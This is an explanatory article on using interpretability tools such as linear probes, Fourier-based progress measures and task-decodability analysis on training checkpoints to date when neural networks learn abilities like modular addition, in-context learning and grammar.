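# Probes, attention analysis, steering vectors, sparse autoencoders and CKA as tools for studying how neural networks learn during training

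## Grokking, in-context learning and the checkpoints that record them

A neural network learns by adjusting many numerical weights. Researchers usually track its progress with the loss, a single number that measures how far its outputs are from the right answers. The loss can fall smoothly while a particular ability appears suddenly, or stay flat for thousands of steps while the network switches from one way of solving a problem to another. Interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, can reveal changes that the loss doesn't show. Researchers built most of its tools for finished models, but the tools also run on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

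Linear probes test whether a simple classifier can decode a property from a network's internal activity. Attention analysis follows how information moves between words. Steering vectors push a model's output toward some trait. Sparse autoencoders split internal activity into many separate features, and centered kernel alignment compares the internal geometry of two networks. Researchers can use all five to make claims such as "this formed at step 1,000", but it is often unclear exactly what that step refers to.

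### What a checkpoint contains

At each training step, the network processes a batch of examples, and an optimiser then slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would lower the loss on that batch. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step. Loading it gives a working model as it was at that step.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and learn to predict the next one. Their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave the actual next token, averaged over a lot of text. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats and a probability of one gives a loss of zero.

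Modern language models are transformers, an architecture whose parts all add to a running sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the computation at each token position as

h_L = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L)

where h_0 is the embedding, a vector that stands for the input token, and each bracket holds what one layer contributes. The running sum is the residual stream. Its value for a given input, layer and position is a hidden state, typically a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers.

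The Attn terms come from attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head gives the current and earlier tokens weights that sum to one, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the residual stream. The MLP terms come from small networks (multi-layer perceptrons) that work on each position separately. After the last layer, a single matrix called the readout turns the final hidden state into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A fixed formula then converts the scores to probabilities. Because the readout is linear, the final hidden state can contain information that doesn't affect the output, if that information lies in directions that the matrix maps to zero.

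### Steps, tokens and percentages

Few companies publish their checkpoints, so research on training relies on a handful of public series. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released *Pythia*, a set of 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size comes in two versions, one trained on a text collection called the Pile and the other on the same collection without its near-duplicates. Within each version, every model processed the same data in the same order. The team saved 154 checkpoints of each model, at initialisation, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on by doubling up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. Saving only every 1,000 steps would have missed the ten checkpoints between steps 1 and 512.

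The Allen Institute for AI has since published longer series of checkpoints. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) released hundreds. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the second generation of models, which came with thousands. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) presents the third, for which the institute released every intermediate checkpoint it had saved.

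Papers date their findings in steps, in tokens or as a percentage of training, which are easy to confuse. The number of tokens equals the number of steps multiplied by the batch size and the sequence length. Each Pythia step processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. The final step numbers below for OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 come from the checkpoint lists in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026). The number for the first OLMo is its total training tokens divided by the tokens per step.

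| Main pretraining run | Tokens per step | Final step | Total tokens | 1,000 steps as share of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all sizes | 2,097,152 | 143,000 | 300 billion | 0.70% |
| OLMo 7B | about 4.2 million | about 587,000 | 2.46 trillion | 0.17% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4,194,304 | 928,646 | 3.9 trillion | 0.11% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 4,194,304 | 1,413,814 | 5.93 trillion | 0.07% |

The larger OLMo 2 models, at 13 and 32 billion parameters, take 8,388,608 tokens per step.

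The Pythia paper reports that after step 65,000, in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy on some tasks begins to correlate with how often the relevant terms occur in the training data. That step is 136 billion tokens into training, or 45% of the run. An OLMo 2 7B model reaches the same number of tokens at about step 32,500, which is 3.5% of its run. "Halfway through training" in one family can therefore mean "near the beginning" in another. Matching checkpoints by token count may not make them comparable either, because model size, data and learning rate all differ.

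Late checkpoints are easy to misread in two other ways. First, Olmo 3 was pretrained in three stages, and the step counter restarts at each, so "step 1,000" refers to three different models. The number of tokens per step also changes. The second stage covers 100 billion tokens and its checkpoints run to at least step 47,600, so each step covers at most about 2.1 million tokens, half as many as in the first stage. Second, the final model may not lie on the training path. Walsh and colleagues ran the last stretch of OLMo 2 7B's training three times, with the data in different orders, and averaged the resulting weights. The averaging alone could cause a jump between the last saved step and the released model.

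### Grokking, and a network with a known answer

The clearest case of a loss curve that hides something comes from much smaller networks. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained two-layer transformers to fill in tables of binary operations, such as division modulo 97 (arithmetic that wraps around at 97, as a clock wraps around at 12). Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network couldn't see its numerical value. When they trained a network on half of the table, its accuracy on that half was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and approached perfection only near step 1,000,000. They called this late jump grokking, meaning generalisation to held-out data long after the network has fitted its training data.

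How long a network takes to generalize depends heavily on the amount of training data. For one task, with roughly 25 to 30% of the table available for training, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the median time by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, the gap between the training and validation accuracy curves mostly closes. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other interventions.

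Grokking is useful for testing interpretability tools because, in one case, researchers worked out what the network had learned. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo p = 113. Given the input "a b =", the network had to output c = a + b mod 113. The training data was 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830. The network had 128-dimensional hidden states, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It was trained for 40,000 epochs using the AdamW optimiser with weight decay 1. Each epoch, or pass through the training data, was a single step because every step used all the training pairs. The network fitted its training pairs quickly but generalised only after about 10,000 epochs.

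Its solution is trigonometric. Pick a whole number k, called a frequency, and set w = 2πk/p. The embedding places the number a on a circle at angle wa, as the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two with the angle-addition identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Adding numbers has become adding angles, and the wrap-around comes free, because a full turn of the circle leads back to the start. Finally the output weights compute, for every candidate answer c,

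cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This is a fixed linear function of two quantities the network already has. It reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when c = a + b mod p.

A small case shows it working. Let p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, so the right answer is 8 mod 7 = 1. With k = 1 the angle w is 51.4 degrees. The number 3 has cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and the number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The first identity gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62, which is indeed the cosine of 51.4 degrees, the angle that belongs to 1. The scores for the seven candidates are then:

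| c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the correct answer scores highest, at 1, but its neighbours score 0.62. Adding a second frequency widens the lead from 0.38 to 1.60, because the waves all peak together only at the correct c. At p = 113, the runner-up scores 0.998 with a single frequency. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

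The evidence for this account is unusually good. A weighted sum of the five cosine terms explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When the researchers deleted every part of the scores outside the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the ten directions in the MLP activity that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

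### Restricted and excluded loss

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the finished mechanism, they could measure how much of it was in place at each point in training. For a fixed candidate answer, the scores over all pairs (a, b) form a 113 × 113 grid, which a Fourier transform rewrites as a sum of waves. They built two measures by deleting some of these waves.

Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the frequencies that the final circuit uses, plus a constant, are kept. If it is low, the circuit alone can do the task. Excluded loss, computed on the training pairs, is the loss when those key frequencies are deleted and the rest are kept. A memorised lookup table should spread over all frequencies, so deleting the five key ones barely hurts it. High excluded loss on pairs the network gets right therefore means that its correct answers have come to depend on the circuit.

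The two measures, together with the total size of the weights, split the run into three phases.

- **Memorisation, epochs 0 to 1,400.** Training loss and excluded loss fall together, while test loss and restricted loss stay high. The network fits its training pairs without the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** Training and test loss are both flat. Excluded loss climbs, restricted loss starts to fall and the weights shrink. The network is moving from the lookup table to the circuit, and neither ordinary curve registers it.
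- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** Test loss suddenly drops. Excluded loss levels off and the weights shrink sharply, as weight decay removes the memorising components that the network no longer needs.

Most of the learning therefore happens before the event that looks like the moment of learning. We could reasonably say the network learned modular addition at epoch 1,400, when the circuit starts to form, at epoch 9,400, when excluded loss has stopped rising, or at some point in the following few thousand epochs, when the network starts to get new pairs right. The boundaries between these stages are also less sharp than they look, because restricted loss keeps falling through the cleanup, so the circuit is still improving while the memorised solution disappears.

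The role of weight decay is less settled than the phases. In the experiments of Nanda and colleagues, networks without weight decay or some other regularisation (any pressure toward simpler solutions) did not grok. But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their most dramatic example, the one with the million-step delay. A gradual pressure toward smaller weights explains the 113 case well, but it cannot be the only route to grokking.

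A larger limitation of restricted and excluded loss is that researchers can compute them only after reverse-engineering the final network, because both measures require its five frequencies as input. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are specific to small networks on one task and can't predict when the jump will come. Progress measures are quantities computed from a model's internals that change gradually while a mechanism forms. Barez and colleagues say that researchers usually derive them from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nobody has a completed mechanism for most of what a language model can do, which is a reason to use general tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders that don't require a known circuit.

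The other reservation is about grokking itself, which Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) call an edge case in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*. It occurs mostly on small algorithmic datasets, and attempts to find its standard form in realistic training have failed. On images and other kinds of data, researchers have had to induce it by greatly scaling up the initial weights. Barez and colleagues note that general-purpose language models have shown conceptually similar behaviour, but they agree that no one has shown that the quantitative results carry over to large-scale pretraining. This caution seems right, because the modular-addition network passes over the same 3,830 examples thousands of times, while a large language model processes most of its text about once. That network is best used to check tools against a known answer, since a tool that misdates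 a change there deserves little trust on other models.

### In-context learning

Language models also go through an abrupt transition, which involves in-context learning. In-context learning means doing a task better because of examples or earlier text in the prompt, with no change to the weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that researchers measure two different things under that name. One is few-shot performance, which is how well a model does a task, such as translation, after seeing several worked examples in the prompt. The other is a model's general tendency to predict later tokens better than earlier ones, because it has more text to go on.

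Olsson and colleagues used the second meaning, so they did not have to choose a task. Their score is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A more negative score means that the extra 450 tokens improve the model's predictions more. They chose these positions somewhat arbitrarily and report that other positions lead to the same conclusions.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" trained 34 models and measured in-context learning during training as the gain, in nats, from predicting at position 500 rather than position 50. In models with more than one layer, the gain was below 0.15 nats early on, rose to roughly 0.4 nats between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, taking a geometric average. Larger models ended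 at about the same gain as smaller ones, but the gain stayed small in one-layer models. No change in the learning rate or weight decay was scheduled during the rise, though induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, formed at the same time.

The change appeared in the training loss only as a small bump. The loss on individual tokens is much more informative. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared earlier in the text. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs". An average over many thousands of tokens combines these improvements and declines into one number.

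In-context learning may keep changing even though the score stays flat after 5 billion tokens. Prediction at the 50th token improves throughout training, so, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge, the model may well need new mechanisms to keep predicting later tokens better by the same margin. Few-shot in-context learning can also follow a different course, and in some small-scale settings it appears and later fades.

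Whether a study can detect a change in this window also depends on which checkpoints it uses. In Pythia, 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is roughly step 1,200 to step 2,400, and the suite has only one checkpoint in that range, at step 2,000. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* uses 27 Pythia checkpoints, but none between step 1,000 and step 3,000. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), which studies the order in which skills emerge across several model families, samples about 20 checkpoints per model from up to the first trillion tokens, leaving gaps of many billions of tokens. This spacing suits slow changes, but a transition as quick as the one that Olsson and colleagues found would fall between two checkpoints, which would not show whether it was sudden. Olsson and colleagues had the same difficulty with their large models, for which they had only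 15 checkpoints.

### Presence, use and arrangement

The date a tool gives also depends on what kind of fact it detects. The modular-addition network is a useful example because three questions about it can have visibly different answers.

The embedding of the modulo-113 network has substantial weight at six frequencies, so anyone who examined the embedding alone would report that all six are present.

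Only five of the six frequencies matter much in the rest of the network. The sixth is present, but the later layers largely ignore it. To find this out, Nanda and colleagues had to trace the frequencies through to the output and delete them one at a time to see which deletions raised the loss. Removing a component to measure its effect is called ablation, and it can support the claim that a network uses the component, which decoding alone cannot. Barez and colleagues say more generally that probing shows what information someone can decode from a representation, while a claim about mechanism needs evidence about how the network produces its behaviour.

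*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) examines how embeddings are arranged in a toy network that adds the embedding vectors of two numbers and passes the result to a decoder. Suppose the vectors for 5 and 9 add up to the same point as the vectors for 6 and 8. Then a network trained on 6 + 8 = 14 gets 5 + 9 right without having seen it, because the decoder receives an identical input. The four vectors form a parallelogram. The researchers measured the share of possible parallelograms that a set of embeddings contained, from 0 for random vectors to 1 for evenly spaced points on a line. Accuracy predicted from the embeddings' structure closely matched the accuracy they measured. In a transformer learning modular addition, generalisation also coincided with the appearance of structure in the embeddings. A test of whether the embeddings identify each number could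 give the same result before and after this change, because random vectors identify numbers just as well as orderly ones do.

The presence, arrangement and use of information in a network can change at different training steps, and researchers still dispute whether representations in grokking networks change before test accuracy does. A linear probe mainly detects whether information is present, and centered kernel alignment detects how it is arranged. Steering vectors provide evidence of use, because researchers alter the hidden states with them and measure the effect on the output. Attention patterns and sparse-autoencoder features describe what a network contains, and they become evidence of use only when someone removes a head or a feature and measures the effect.

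## Linear probes fitted at successive checkpoints

Researchers have used linear probes to look for properties as different as whether a noun is plural and where a city is located. Probes take little compute to fit, so researchers can run the same test at dozens of checkpoints and plot the accuracy as a curve. Readers can easily mistake that curve for a record of what the network learned and when.

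### Fitting the probe

To probe a checkpoint, researchers freeze its weights, run labelled inputs through the model, and save the hidden state h of each input at a chosen layer and token position. They then fit a classifier, usually a logistic regression, which turns h into a probability for each possible label c:

p(c | h) = exp(w_c · h + b_c) / Σ_k exp(w_k · h + b_k)

Fitting means choosing the weights w and offsets b that minimise

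−(1/n) Σ_i log p(y_i | h_i) + λ Σ_c ‖w_c‖²

over n examples with correct labels y_i. The last term penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights and few examples can otherwise fit noise. If the property is a number instead of a label, ridge regression does the same job with squared error. The researchers then score the probe on held-out inputs and repeat the whole procedure at the next checkpoint.

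*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), a study of how language models retrieve items from a prompt, uses a typical method. Each prompt places 20 objects in 20 lettered boxes. The probe takes the 1,280-number hidden state at a box's letter, halfway up a 30-layer model, and predicts that box's position in the list, so guessing would score 5%. The researchers fitted the probe on 1,000 prompts and tested it on another 1,000. They did this eight times with fresh prompts, which shows how much the accuracy varies by chance. A difference between two checkpoints that is smaller than this variation is weak evidence that the model changed.

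The train-test split and the choice of layer can both distort the curve of probe scores across checkpoints. A probe may score well on a new sentence only because the same words appeared in its training data, so *Learning to Read Out* (2026) keeps all items that share a dictionary form on the same side of the split. Choosing the best layer at each checkpoint by its test score inflates the result, and Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, discarded one of their older plots for this reason.

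### Refitting a probe or carrying it forward

At the next checkpoint, researchers can refit the probe on the new hidden states to test whether the information is present, or apply the old probe with its weights unchanged to test whether the information is still in the same direction.

A two-dimensional example shows how much the accuracy of a refitted probe can differ from that of an old one. Suppose that "yes" inputs cluster around the point (1, 0) and "no" inputs around (−1, 0), with random scatter of standard deviation 0.5 in each direction. The best probe checks whether the first coordinate is positive, and it is right 97.7% of the time. Further training then rotates every hidden state by an angle θ, so the "yes" cluster moves to (cos θ, sin θ) and the "no" cluster to the opposite point. A refitted probe rotates with the clusters and stays 97.7% accurate. The old probe still uses the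 first coordinate, where each cluster's centre is now only cos θ from zero, so its accuracy drops to Φ(2 cos θ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Rotation | Refitted probe | Carried-forward probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 45° | 97.7% | 92.1% |
| 60° | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 90° | 97.7% | 50.0% |
| 180° | 97.7% | 2.3% |

At 90 degrees, the old probe performs at chance, even though the network has lost no information and may behave exactly as before if its later layers rotated too. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so an outdated probe's accuracy tends to fall to chance and rarely drops far below it.

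Real probes can go out of date quickly. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training. The hidden states still held the information, since a linear map plus a shift, fitted on unlabeled pairs of old and new hidden states, restored the probes in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance, so the hidden states had also changed shape, which the example above leaves out.

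Other probes transfer well. *Represented but misread* (2026) takes probes for a text's authorship from base language models and tests them on the post-trained versions, which have been trained further to act as assistants. At the token positions of the text itself, the separation between the two classes (d′, measured in standard deviations) fell by at most 0.15 at any depth, averaged across models. The probes transferred less well at the position where the model forms its answer. Whether a carried-forward probe is outdated can therefore depend on the token position, even within the same pair of models.

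How well a probe works on later checkpoints also depends on its design. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) uses more elaborate probes to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one design's score fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints. Another design's score stayed between 0.716 and 0.768 on later checkpoints of the language model Apertus-8B.

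Some studies instead refit the probe and compare the old and new directions. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), probes fitted before and after reinforcement learning both decode almost perfectly, but their directions differ. A difference in direction is weaker evidence of change than the failure of a carried-forward probe. When several directions separate the classes equally well, two fits can find different ones even if the hidden states haven't changed.

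### Controls and the errors they catch

Even an untrained network passes on a lot of information about its input. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave Olmo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a large vector to the hidden states of one of them, and used a probe at the last token to identify the altered sentence. At step 0, with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, it was right 98.3% of the time. Only the gain over step 0 can be credited to training. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, calling information "decodable" if a probe can extract it and "emergent" only if the probe does better on the trained network than on a random one with the same architecture.

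Refitting the probe on randomly shuffled labels checks for a different error. Held-out accuracy should then be at chance, and a higher score suggests that test information has leaked into the fitting. Rubin and colleagues got 11.3%, consistent with chance. They also ran trials in which they altered no sentence, where accuracy should again be at chance. It was in untrained networks, but in a pretrained model the probe scored above chance for reasons they couldn't find, so they drew no conclusions from that comparison.

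The input words alone may also be enough to predict the label. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, one every 1,000 steps, with four sets of paired sentences. In the simplest moral set, the two sentences differ by one loaded word ("She betrayed the woman", "She greeted the woman"). In a harder set, milder words change the meaning of the same act, as when someone lies to protect a brother or to humiliate him. The probes were compared with a classifier given only the words of each sentence, without their order or any hidden states.

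| Property | Accuracy from words alone | Step at which the probe reaches 70% | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral, one loaded word | 86% | 1,000 | 96.0% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 80% | 2,000 | 97.6% |
| Moral, depends on context | 63% | 5,000 | 76.9% |
| Grammatical or not | 59% | 6,000 | 77.4% |

The easier a set is to solve from words alone (second column), the earlier its probe succeeds (third column), without exception. The dates in the third column may therefore reflect differences between the test sentences as much as the order in which the model learned what the sets test.

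To fix this, Reblitz-Richardson fitted the context-dependent probe on three types of sentence and tested it on a fourth, which shared almost no telltale words with the others. Accuracy on the fourth type was 55% at initialisation, 67% at step 2,000 and about 82% from step 9,000 on, compared with about 60% for the words-only classifier. These results place the change between steps 2,000 and 9,000, which is less precise than a date of step 5,000, but they are much better evidence that the model had begun to combine words.

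In the same study, the loaded-word probe was too easy to show changes later in training. It reached about 95% by step 4,000 and stayed there for the other 32,000 steps. Reblitz-Richardson then measured how much random noise could be added to the hidden states before the probe failed. This tolerance fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, but mostly because the overall size of the hidden states changed. After a correction for size, it went from 13.8 to 15.0. Probes for harder properties can keep improving for longer. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the error of a truth probe on Olmo 3 7B fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first training stage and 0.105 at the end of the second.

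Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), deal with memorisation by the probe itself. Each word in the vocabulary gets a fixed random label, so "cat" might always be a 7. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, but a probe can still predict them on new sentences if it can identify each word and has memorised its label. Shuffled labels cannot reveal this, because shuffling gives the same word different labels in different places. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If a part-of-speech probe scores 95% and its control scores 70%, selectivity is 25 points. If both scores rise by ten points between two checkpoints, the more likely explanation is that words have become easier to identify, so the rise is weak evidence that the network has learned more grammar.

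### Description length

Accuracy also ignores how hard the probe had to work. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov addressed this in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) by treating probing as a problem of sending a message. Two people both have the hidden states, but only one has the labels. That person sends the probe, and then whatever extra bits the other needs to recover the labels with the probe's help. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, used the version

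L = −E_{θ∼β} [Σ log₂ p_θ(y | x)] + KL(β ‖ γ)

where x is a hidden state, y its label, and β the distribution of probe weights after fitting. The sum is the cost of the labels given the probe. The KL term is the cost of the probe, measured by how far β has moved from a simple starting distribution γ.

For example, sending a thousand yes-or-no labels takes 1,000 bits if the receiver has no probe. With a probe that always gives the right label a probability of 0.9, the labels take 152 bits, but the probe must be sent too. A 100-bit probe brings the total to 252 bits, and a 600-bit probe brings it to 752. Both probes have the same accuracy, but the property is laid out more simply in a representation that needs only the 100-bit probe. Across checkpoints, a falling description length can show that a representation is becoming more orderly after accuracy has levelled off.

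### Grammar in ALBERT, RoBERTa and BERT

The early studies of probes over training used ALBERT, RoBERTa and BERT, transformers that learn by filling in hidden words in a sentence. In *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) trained ALBERT for a million steps. They used linear probes because of Hewitt and Liang's argument about selectivity. Probes for parts of speech and phrase types improved rapidly in the first 100,000 steps and then stopped improving. Probes for semantic roles (who did what to whom) peaked at around step 150,000 and then got slightly worse, although the model was still improving at its training task. The researchers suggest that the layers they probed lost some of this information.

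*Probing Across Time* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) examined 62 checkpoints of RoBERTa across a million training steps. For linguistic properties, 97% of the improvement came within the first 20% of training. On most factual and commonsense tests, the model took more than half of training to reach 97% of its best score, and on most reasoning tests it showed little or no stable learning.

The usual summary, that models learn grammar before facts, rests on an uneven comparison. Only one set of linguistic tests used a trained probe. The factual and reasoning tests used the model's own predictions, which can lag behind what a probe can decode. The finding still holds for grammar, because a separate grammar test that also used the model's own predictions improved about as fast as the probes, and faster on some items. The study had no trained probe for facts, so they may have been decodable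 earlier than the model's predictions showed.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues studied BERT at more closely spaced checkpoints. A public set of BERT checkpoints covers 2 million steps and five random initialisations, but the first one after initialisation is at step 20,000. By then, performance on many tasks had already stabilised. They therefore repeated the early training and saved 29 more checkpoints up to step 20,000. They probed 290 models on nine tasks, for a total of 2,610 runs.

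Probe performance rose steeply between step 1,000 and step 10,000, which is 0.5% of the way through training. By step 10,000, probes for parts of speech and topic had passed 90% of their final score. Grammatical dependencies and coreference (which words refer to the same thing) took until about step 100,000, and names of people and organisations kept improving after that. The step-0 control also mattered here, because probes on the random network already scored above 60% on parts of speech and coreference.

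Syntax levelled off after 10% of training in ALBERT and 20% in RoBERTa, while parts of speech levelled off after 0.5% in BERT. The models and data differ, but so do the thresholds (97% of the improvement in RoBERTa, 90% of the final score in BERT) and the batch sizes, so these figures don't show that BERT learned grammar 40 times as fast as RoBERTa.

The directions used by the probes kept changing after their scores had settled. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues treated each probe's directions as a subspace and measured the angles between the subspaces of successive checkpoints. For a probe with a single direction, this is the ordinary angle between the old direction and the new one. The angle was about 45 degrees during the steep phase and still 5 to 20 degrees at the end of training. Late checkpoints are separated by many more training steps, so the change per step slowed far more than these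 angles suggest. Some of the angle may also come from refitting the probe. However, the description length for parts of speech kept falling after accuracy had levelled off, which supports the view that the representations were still changing.

Models trained from different random initialisations had subspaces more than 80 degrees apart, making them nearly unrelated. But the layers where each kind of information was easiest to decode were similar across initialisations. Researchers can therefore compare when and at what depth a property appears in different training runs, but they can't reuse a probe from one run on another.

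### City maps and fixed random projections

Language is a difficult test because nobody knows what the ideal representation would look like. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) instead uses a known map of 5,075 real cities, each with an arbitrary code. Small transformers learn to answer geometric questions about the cities, such as the distance between c_0865 and c_4879, without ever receiving coordinates. Park then fits a linear probe to recover each city's position from the hidden states.

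In a model trained on angles between cities, the loss first reached a plateau while nearby cities began to cluster. The probe's fit improved shortly before the model's answers did, and a map formed as the loss dropped. The representation was essentially fixed after about the first 15% of training, while the loss kept falling and accuracy kept rising. From the probe alone, we would conclude that learning ended at 15%. Presumably the rest of the network was still getting better at using the map, although the probe can't show this. Park also rotated the representations and found that models with similar decoded maps looked very different in other directions, which a coordinate probe does not measure.

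Another weakness of refitting a probe is that both the network and the probe change between checkpoints. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, propose "passive" probes that never change. They draw 256 random directions a once, without reference to any property, and follow the projections a · h through training. In a stricter version, they remove the part of each direction that affects the model's output. They measure how strongly the projections correlate with the finished model's error on each item, and compare this with a ridge regression refitted at every checkpoint.

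| Image task | Refitted probe, start → end | Passive probes, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating surface angles | 0.093 → 0.187 | 0.018 → 0.026 |
| Classification | 0.011 → 0.189 | 0.0019 → 0.0023 |
| Filling in a missing region | 0.062 → 0.201 | 0.0007 → 0.0048 |

The numbers are squared correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. In classification, the refitted probe improved about seventeenfold, while the passive probes hardly changed.

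Some of this gap arises because the classification model's hidden states have 192 dimensions. If activity were spread evenly over all of them, a random direction would recover on average only 1/192 of what the best direction does, or about 0.001 when the best reaches 0.189. The passive curve can therefore stay flat while decodable information increases greatly, as long as that information occupies few directions. Passive probes are better suited to testing whether a property has come to dominate the hidden states as a whole. They are a useful check on refitted probes but can't replace them.

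### Task identity while in-context learning forms

A model that learns from examples in a prompt has to work out which task the examples show. Han, Song and colleagues (2024) tracked this in a 12-layer transformer in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. Each prompt held 20 input-output pairs. Each input was 16 numbers, split into four groups of four, and the outputs in a prompt depended on only one group. A model that identifies the right group needs about four examples to find the rule, while one that doesn't may need 16.

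The error for one group dropped abruptly at epoch 10, and its hidden states at layer 5 split off from the rest. The error for the other three groups fell in two smaller steps, at epochs 10 and 40, and they eventually formed separate clusters too. To test whether the model used these clusters, the researchers replaced the layer-5 hidden states for one group with the average for another. While three groups still shared a cluster, swaps among those three barely changed the error, but swaps between clusters raised it sharply. After all four had separated, every swap to a different group raised the error sharply, so the later layers were using the separation.

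Han and colleagues tested checkpoints of OLMo 7B on 12 tasks that were more natural, such as finding the first noun in a sentence or combining two binary numbers. They took each prompt's hidden state, found its ten nearest neighbours and counted how often the majority came from the same task, rather than fitting a linear probe. This "task decodability" rose together with accuracy during pretraining, and more gradually than in the small model. Nearest neighbours can miss a task signal that occupies only a few directions, which a linear probe could find, so the method may date the signal's appearance too late.

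Their experiments on a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B, show that decodability and accuracy can also come apart.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Binary tasks: decodability | Binary tasks: accuracy | Word tasks: decodability | Word tasks: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.43 | 26.2% | 0.68 | 25.5% |
| First 10 layers fine-tuned | 0.85 | 90.2% | 0.95 | 69.4% |
| Last 10 layers fine-tuned | 0.43 | 66.3% | 0.68 | 33.9% |
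| Prompt with a stronger hint of the task | 0.90 | 57.2% | 0.97 | 34.4% |

Further training of the last ten layers raised accuracy on the binary tasks by 40 points without changing decodability, which the researchers measured in earlier layers. Stronger prompting made the word tasks almost perfectly decodable but raised accuracy by only nine points. A rise in task decodability during pretraining is therefore good evidence that a model is getting better at telling tasks apart, but not that it can perform them.

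Some studies have fitted linear probes for in-context information. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) fits one to small models that copy either the first or the last item of a list. After pretraining, the probe could strongly distinguish the two tasks only in models whose training mix had been unbalanced. Ravulapalli and Chadha probed Pythia models over the course of pretraining for which item a prompt had paired with which name. In models with at least 1 billion parameters, their probes ended at 65 to 71% accuracy, compared with 17% for picking at random among the items in the prompt. In the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, the probes never reliably beat that baseline.

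### Decodable information that the network may not use

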